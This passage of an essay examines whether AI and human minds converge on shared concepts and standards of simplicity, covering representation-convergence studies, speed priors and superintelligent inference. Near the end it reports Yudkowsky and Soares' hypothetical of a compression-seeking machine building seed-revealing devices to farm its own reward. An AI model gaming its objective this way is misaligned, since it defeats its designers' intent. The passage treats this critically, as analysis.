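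Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Some networks learn to represent two things as similar if they occur together more often than by chance. Suppose lemons and the colour yellow each appear in 1 percent of scenes. By chance, they would appear together in one scene in 10,000. If they actually appear together in 16 scenes in 10,000, the network should learn a similarity of log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If every event left a distinct trace in photographs and in text, networks trained on either would learn the same 4 bits. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph contains, so the argument is exact only for an idealised world, as Huh and colleagues accept.

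Their test with colours suggests that the argument holds to some extent in the real world. Networks trained on text arranged colour names roughly as people perceive the colours, and a calculation based on which colours occur together in photographs gave much the same arrangement.

### Neighbours and distances

Researchers have since argued about what the networks have in common. Two networks can give items the same nearest neighbours but different relative distances. Suppose one network places a cat, a dog and a car at positions 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 3. In both, the cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and the car's nearest neighbour is the dog. But the gap between dog and car is nine times the gap between cat and dog in the first network, and only twice as large in the second.

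*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that a network's size alone can raise some similarity scores. Longer lists of numbers make accidental resemblance more likely. Networks with more layers also give researchers more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger's team shuffled the captions among the pictures, recalculated the scores and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced.

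Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of networks. The correlation between a language network's ability and its agreement with vision networks stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by shared neighbours, but fell from 0.86 to 0.45 with a common measure that depends on distances. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart things are.

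The number of pictures also affects the result. In a set of 1,024, there may be only one other picture of a car, so it will be a neighbour in both networks. In a set of millions, the neighbour in a vision network might be a car in the same pose, and in a language network a caption about the same model of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the set grew from 1,024 to 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, and agreement held steady when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the set. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that the trend towards closer agreement levels off in recent language models.

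*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for agreement on a larger scale. For each network, it joined all the items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then compared which items the networks linked. More capable networks agreed more about the links, but this trend faded when the lengths of the links also had to match.

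Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the conflict among these studies to their different measures. On the pairs of networks they examined, about 88 percent of the shared links in such trees join nearest neighbours, so the trees add little to the simpler test. They also trace the loss of the trend in distances partly to picking the best match among many layers. When they fixed the layer in advance, agreement was still higher for larger language networks. They therefore leave open whether networks are converging on the same overall arrangement.

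Other work suggests that networks agree more closely than the neighbour scores indicate. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines the direction in which a network's internal numbers must move to make a given word or label most likely. A single rotation roughly maps one network's directions onto another's, even for words not used to find the rotation. According to *Representing Beauty* (2025), Jha and colleagues translated between the representations of different networks without matched examples.

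### Shared data, senses and goals

These networks may agree because people selected the data they learned from. Photographers choose what to photograph, and people write captions about what interests them. Two networks could therefore both reflect human attention rather than the structure of the world. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the sample, but people also designed the instruments that produce them. Huh and colleagues themselves note that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could make the networks more alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes the inference from agreement between networks to a single underlying reality, and warns that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations.

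*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that concepts depend on a mind's senses, limits and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. To show the effect of goals, the post describes a game on a board of 36 black and white squares, where players can change any square's colour. One player earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another earns points for black squares in the middle and white ones around the edge. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "edge". A player with enough memory could instead list all 36 squares separately, without these concepts.

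The game is a good counterexample to the claim that minds always use the same concepts, but it doesn't conflict with the theorem. The squares start with random colours, so knowing one square's colour doesn't help predict another's, and a natural latent has no connection to explain. The players' concepts come entirely from the scoring rules. In a gas, by contrast, the two ends are connected regardless of anyone's goals.

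Defenders reply that the hypothesis is about minds with general abilities. Humans can't see radio waves or infrared light, but as our abilities grew, we found both concepts useful. If the two players shared a board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do. A mind could avoid natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take exponentially more computation.

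The point about general ability makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can say that any mind without the expected concepts isn't general enough. Under the reply, the hypothesis would still be false if capable, general systems with different goals failed to converge. A mind can also learn a concept without relying on it. People have worked out what honeybee dances mean, but we don't use the bees' concepts to find our own food.

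### Convergence that can break

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, a more modest proposal from May 2026, compares shared concepts to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. Their ancestors were very different, but both have to swim fast, so they evolved similar bodies. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they look quite different. On this hypothesis, learners with similar data and pressures will often form the same concepts, but they may stop agreeing if their architecture or training changes. We therefore can't infer that a concept is natural just because similar learners share it.

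An image-recognition network may label ordinary photographs much as people do. But someone can alter a picture of an apple so slightly that people hardly notice, and the network will confidently call it a toaster. Its concept of an apple matches ours only on ordinary pictures. Fort and colleagues trained networks to give consistent answers for the same picture at several resolutions. Fooling these networks usually required changing the image in ways that people could recognise. For example, they labelled an elephant a dinosaur when the image was altered to make it green and spiky.

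The difference in design evidently affected how closely the networks' concepts matched ours. Wentworth's supporters could answer that an apple remains an apple when we see it from further away, and that the first networks had missed this fact about the world. On that reading, the new design brought the networks' concepts closer to ours by making the networks better learners, so the example fits both hypotheses.

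A better test would be to train very different architectures on the same data and compare their concepts on unusual cases. The orbit networks, which favoured ellipses or forces depending on how many past positions they could use, suggest that some concepts would differ between architectures. Nearly all the current evidence comes from similar networks trained on human data. The convergent abstraction hypothesis explains that evidence as well as Wentworth's does, and it requires fewer claims about the world.

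### From shared concepts to shared rankings

Even if different minds shared our concepts, they might not rank theories as we do. Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge partly because they are biased towards simple solutions, a bias they think grows stronger as networks get larger. If they are right, the shared concepts result partly from a shared preference for simplicity, so they aren't independent evidence that a different kind of mind would have that preference. A network built from components that favour complicated functions might not converge on the same concepts.

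The theorem on natural latents also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it is short or preserves simple laws. If Alice records temperatures in kelvins and Bob writes the same digits backwards, each can translate the other's records, but a law that is simple in Alice's numbers can be complicated in Bob's.

| Pressure in a sealed container | Alice's temperature | Bob's temperature |
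|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300 | 003 |
| 1.1 | 330 | 033 |
| 1.2 | 360 | 063 |

Both records contain exactly the same information, so if one is a natural latent, the other is too. Alice can say that pressure is proportional to temperature, but Bob has to add a rule for reversing the digits. Nobody would choose Bob's notation, but physicists sometimes replace temperature with its reciprocal to shorten certain equations. David Lewis wanted natural properties to determine which vocabulary we should use to compare theories. Natural latents could at most determine what information the vocabulary should carry, and the same information can be written in many ways.

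Two minds with the same concepts and notation could still disagree if they weighed simplicity against fit differently. If Carol's coin landed heads 1,040 times in 2,000 tosses, the Akaike Information Criterion would favour a biased coin, while the stricter Bayesian Information Criterion would favour a fair one. With 1,100 heads, both would favour a biased coin.

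## A reasoner with far more computing power: what would count as simple?

A superintelligence could differ from us in many ways, but the easiest to reason about is that it would have more computing time, memory and data. Even if it were otherwise like us, observing the same world, using the same language and preferring shorter theories, the extra resources could change which theories it chose, because some short theories take an extremely long time to use.

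### Counting running time

A program that plays perfect chess can fit on a page. It follows every possible game to the end and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer could finish this calculation, so practical chess programs are longer and look for good moves instead of perfect ones. By description length alone, the perfect program is simpler. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* cites the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's point that this doesn't entirely match our intuitions about simplicity.

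Leonid Levin's measure of complexity counts both length and running time:

Kt(x) = min{|p| + log₂ t(p, x)}

Here |p| is again the length of program p, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. One extra bit of length counts as much as doubling the running time.

The logarithm reflects how long a systematic search would take to find the program. Suppose a computer searches in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i − L) steps, where L is the program's length. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that a program first finishes in the phase that matches its length plus the logarithm of its running time.

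We can give running time an adjustable weight, w, so that a theory's score is L + w·log₂(T), where L is its length and T is the number of steps it takes to run. Suppose theory A is shorter than theory B but slower to run.

| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 bits | 160 bits |
| Running time | 2⁸⁰ steps | 2¹⁰ steps |
| Cost at w = 1 (Levin's measure) | 180 | 170 |
| Cost at w = 0.5 | 140 | 165 |

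Theory B is simpler on Levin's measure, and a systematic search would find it about a thousand times sooner. At w = 0.5, theory A is simpler. The two tie when w is about 0.86. A mind whose computing power is plentiful relative to its memory has a reason to use a low w, so more computing power can favour shorter laws that are harder to use.

A faster computer doesn't have this effect by itself. If every step takes a thousandth of the time, the logarithm falls by about 10 for both theories, so their order stays the same. But speed affects which theories a mind can use before a deadline. Theory A needs about 38 million years at a billion steps per second, but two weeks at a billion billion steps per second.

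Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study deadlines of this kind. For each time limit, they consider the shortest program that prints the data within it. If A and B were the only candidates, this length would be 160 bits for limits below 2⁸⁰ steps and 100 bits from then on. They prove that the longer a search has gone without such a drop, the less likely another one becomes. They found the same pattern in experiments with three very simple kinds of computer.

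More computing power therefore doesn't guarantee shorter laws, and a superintelligence might find that some of ours are already about as short as possible. But the result holds on average across possible programs, and nobody knows whether our universe is typical of them.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

A more powerful mind could have shorter theories than ours, though we might expect more complicated ones. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, each cell on a grid is live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. People who watch the game soon notice gliders, patterns of five live cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps.

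To predict where a glider will be after 4,000 steps, an observer can apply the basic rule 4,000 times, or divide by four to find that it moves 1,000 cells. The second method is much quicker, but it works only until the glider hits something. The observer then needs to know what happens in each kind of collision, and the theory becomes a catalogue of objects and their behaviour.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this game to argue that the structure an observer learns from data depends on its computing power. An observer with unlimited power could simulate the game exactly from the basic rule. An observer with limited power would do better to learn the catalogue, so it would end up with the longer theory.

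Any actual superintelligence would have limited computing power, so it might keep the catalogue for convenience while regarding the short rule as the real theory, much as chemists accept quantum mechanics but usually reason about bonds and reactions.

### Are slow theories less likely to be true?

Schmidhuber went further than Levin and treated a long running time as a reason to doubt a theory. His speed prior resembles Solomonoff's but gives less weight to slow programs. In *The New AI* (2003), he bases it on the postulate that data no program can compute within t steps have a total probability at most proportional to 1/t. He thinks this is plausible if a machine with limited resources is computing the universe.

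Even two versions of the speed prior can rank the two theories in our example differently. Filan and colleagues propose a version that gives each program a weight of 2^(−L)/T, which ranks programs as Levin's measure does and favours theory B by about a thousand to one. They show that Schmidhuber's original version gives a program a weight of roughly 2^(−2L)/T. This version counts length twice and running time once, so it ranks programs as our formula does at w = 0.5 and favours theory A, the slow one, by about a million billion to one.

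A bias towards fast programs works well in a world that is easy to compute. If a deterministic process generates the data quickly enough, a predictor that uses Filan and colleagues' prior makes few mistakes, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. Both versions of the speed prior are computable, unlike Solomonoff's prior, but they take so long to compute that even a superintelligence would probably have to approximate them.

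Quantum mechanics is a good test of whether running time should count against a theory's truth. Its equations are short, but every known general method of solving them on an ordinary computer takes exponentially longer as the system grows. A complete description of 50 particles with two states each can take 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about a million billion. For 300 particles, it can take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists accept the theory anyway because its predictions are very accurate, and they use approximations when they need an answer.

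Schmidhuber drew the opposite conclusion from the amount of computation required. He predicted that large quantum computers would not work well, because the universe would need too many resources to run them. He also predicted that apparently random events, such as neutron decay, follow a short, fast program that nobody has found. In his earlier paper on the speed prior, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he acknowledged that the second prediction goes against mainstream physics.

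These predictions depend on his assumption about the machine. Without it, a long running time makes a theory hard to use but gives us no reason to think it false. Human physicists seem to use a w near zero when they judge whether a theory is true, and a much higher one when they choose how to calculate. Faster computers would mainly affect how they choose to calculate.

### More data

A superintelligence would probably also have more data, and more data can justify a more complicated theory. Under the Bayesian Information Criterion, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than half of ln n, where n is the number of observations. Suppose a student adds a parameter for a slight bend in the spring's line, and it raises the log-likelihood by 0.001 per observation. With 100 observations, the total gain is 0.1, below the threshold of 2.3. The gain passes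 the threshold at about 4,200 observations, and with 10,000 it is 10 against a threshold of 4.6, so the student should keep the bend.

The gain from describing a real effect grows in proportion to n, while the threshold grows only with the logarithm of n, so any real effect eventually passes the threshold, however small. But a superintelligence with a trillion observations wouldn't add parameters indiscriminately, because its threshold would be 13.8, and a parameter that describes nothing real gains only about 0.5 on average by fitting random errors, however much data there is.

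More data can't decide between theories that fit equally well, such as special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory. Data gathered before 2100 also can't decide between "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so a mind that has to plan for later years needs some other basis for choosing.

A learner also can't avoid the problem by having no assumptions. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram trained small neural networks on a curve that might represent a weight bouncing on a spring. They reproduced the curve fairly well but failed to predict how it would continue. Larger networks did better but still fell short. When the networks used a different activation function (the rule for a single neuron's output), the shape of the predicted continuation changed to reflect that function. Wolfram concludes that there is no such thing as a "model-less model".

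### Which human limits would remain?

Griffiths argues that several abilities people regard as essential to intelligence are responses to limited time, computation and communication. One is dividing a problem into subgoals. A planner with enough computation could work out every step to the final goal and would not need subgoals. Griffiths mentions that experts at the board game Go have found some AI systems' moves alien because they couldn't identify a goal behind them. The systems chose those moves for a small expected advantage many steps later.

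This convincingly explains why a machine's reasoning might look untidy to us, but the condition of "enough computation" is hard to meet. If a planner considers ten options at each move, a thousand times more computing power lets it look only three moves further ahead. A superintelligence would still need subgoals or some other shortcut for long plans. Minsky expected every problem-solver to face such limits.

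The effect of limited data also varies between sciences. Griffiths describes the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that adding data is often easier and more successful than designing good inductive biases. But he names particle physics and cosmology as fields where data are scarce. Until the LHC restarts, a superintelligence would have the same recorded collisions as everyone else. Unless it could build its own instruments, it would have to rely on its inductive biases in those two fields, where physicists care most about simple laws.

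### Wolfram's observers

Wolfram thinks the laws of physics reflect the limits of observers. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he describes the "ruliad", the combined result of all possible computations, and says that every observer perceives only a part of it. According to Wolfram, observers who have limited computing power and assume they persist through time must perceive the core laws of known physics. For example, we perceive space as continuous because we average over its smallest elements. An alien intelligence that didn't do this might perceive quite different laws.

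If this is right, it may favour agreement between us and a superintelligence. Even a mind with a trillion times our computing power has a limited amount, so by Wolfram's reasoning it should perceive the same core laws as long as it also sees itself as persisting through time. It would perceive different laws only if it could follow details that we have to average over, and it is unclear how much power that would take. The argument also assumes that physics is computation at the deepest level, which is a claim of Wolfram's own research programme.

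Wolfram argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their outcome with much less computation than the system itself uses. In his view, science succeeds only where shortcuts exist. To illustrate this, he trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. It predicted the simple regions well and the complicated ones only roughly.

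One small network can't show that no shortcut exists. But if some systems have none, they have a theory A and no theory B. A human and a superintelligence could then agree on the short rule, though the superintelligence could follow its consequences further.

### Theories beyond human understanding

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the physicist Matthew Schwartz expects machines to understand nature in ways that we can't follow. He argues that a machine can understand something without being able to teach it to a person, just as we understand calculus but don't expect to teach it to a cat.

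Schwartz's main example is identifying top quarks from the particles they decay into. Physicists traditionally look for features they understand, such as signs of a W boson, one of the decay products. Neural networks do significantly better. Researchers can extract some simple features from a network, but Schwartz says the network always does better than those features alone. He expects the gap to grow.

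The example shows that a skill can exceed our understanding, but not that a law of nature can. The simulated data used to train these networks come from the Standard Model and from what physicists know about how particles behave, although Schwartz says the training uses no insight from the Standard Model. Like the catalogue of gliders, the complicated patterns the networks learn follow from much shorter rules, and in this case people already knew the rules.

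Schwartz also doubts that machines will value symmetry as much as we do. He thinks symmetry matters mainly because it makes physics simpler for us, and electromagnetic fields behave the same whether or not anyone knows about relativity. He is right about the fields, but machines can benefit from symmetry too, as the transformers trained on colliding objects did. AlphaFold 3's designers found it simpler to leave a symmetry out, so machines may value symmetry only when it saves them work.

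Schwartz suggests there may be concepts more powerful than symmetry that humans could never understand. Nothing rules this out, but he gives no example, and perhaps no human could give one.

### What could a mind learn from a falling apple?

Some people expect a superintelligence to need very little data. *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is set in a world where people as brilliant as Einstein are common. The stars begin to flicker, transmitting a picture of about four million bits at one bit per second. Scientists study it for ten years before another arrives, and after a few pictures they have worked out much of the physics of the universe the pictures came from.

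Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The mathematical limit easily allows this. As Yudkowsky says, we can't expect one bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability. If a theory starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than its rivals, 1,000 perfectly chosen bits could make it as probable as them. An uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel webcam frame contains more than seven million bits.

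But most of those bits have no bearing on gravity. In *could a superintelligence deduce*, the computational physicist titotal calculates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times that force. A webcam could show that apples accelerate downwards, but not that masses attract each other. Newton's explanation would require an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. A constant force from the ground, or a camera on an accelerating spaceship, would be a simpler explanation.

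At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics. Neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's played any part in making them, so nobody could correctly infer either law from them.

These objections work best against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's. He says only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, and titotal accepts that it could think of the equations. Any mind that listed enough short theories would eventually list those equations, but it would still have difficulty knowing which theory to believe.

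For a falling apple, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by something like one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. Both theories give the webcam's frames practically the same probability, so a superintelligence would have to rank them almost entirely by simplicity. Newton's theory is easier to calculate with, but Einstein thought his had simpler principles. With so little data, the choice of simplicity measure would matter more than it does for human physicists, who have telescopes and can design experiments.

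### Simplicity as a goal

A mind can use simplicity as a guide to what is true without wanting simple explanations for their own sake. Human scientists often do both, so the difference is easy to miss. Schmidhuber proposed building superintelligent machines whose only goal would be to find simple explanations for everything they observed. He expected these machines to value science and art, and therefore to be interested in the humans who produce them.

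Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticise this proposal in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that such a machine could get far more of what it wanted by building devices that turn a short random "seed" into complicated output and later reveal the seed. Suppose a device uses a 200-bit program and a 100-bit seed to print a million bits that look random. Recording the output takes about a million bits until the machine learns the seed, and about 300 afterwards. The machine could repeat this as often as it liked, without humans, art or any interest in how the universe works.

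Schmidhuber's theory rewards improvement in the learner's own best description, so it rewards the machine when the device reveals the seed. A defender of Schmidhuber could reply that the machine has discovered nothing, because the short description existed all along, but that is true only if we measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. A designer could exclude self-made puzzles, but would then have to specify which explanations are worth having, and simplicity alone doesn't determine that. Herrmann and Schmidhuber write that what produces learning progress for a human may not do so for a machine, although they think the two might eventually converge.

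Conversely, a mind could use simplicity without caring about it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could investigate the unknown without feeling curious, because it had calculated that information is useful. They compare this to a chess player who protects pawns to win but has no attachment to them. A machine could likewise prefer short theories while they helped it predict and drop them when something else worked better.

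They also allow that training could turn a useful habit into a goal. A machine might start to aim for code that uses memory elegantly because this once helped it with another task, and keep doing so afterwards. McAllister gives a similar account of human scientists, who come to find beauty in the features of theories that have worked.

None of these arguments shows that a machine would have a different standard of simplicity. In the devices example, a human would agree with the machine that the program and the seed are a simple explanation of the output, but would probably see no reason to build the device.
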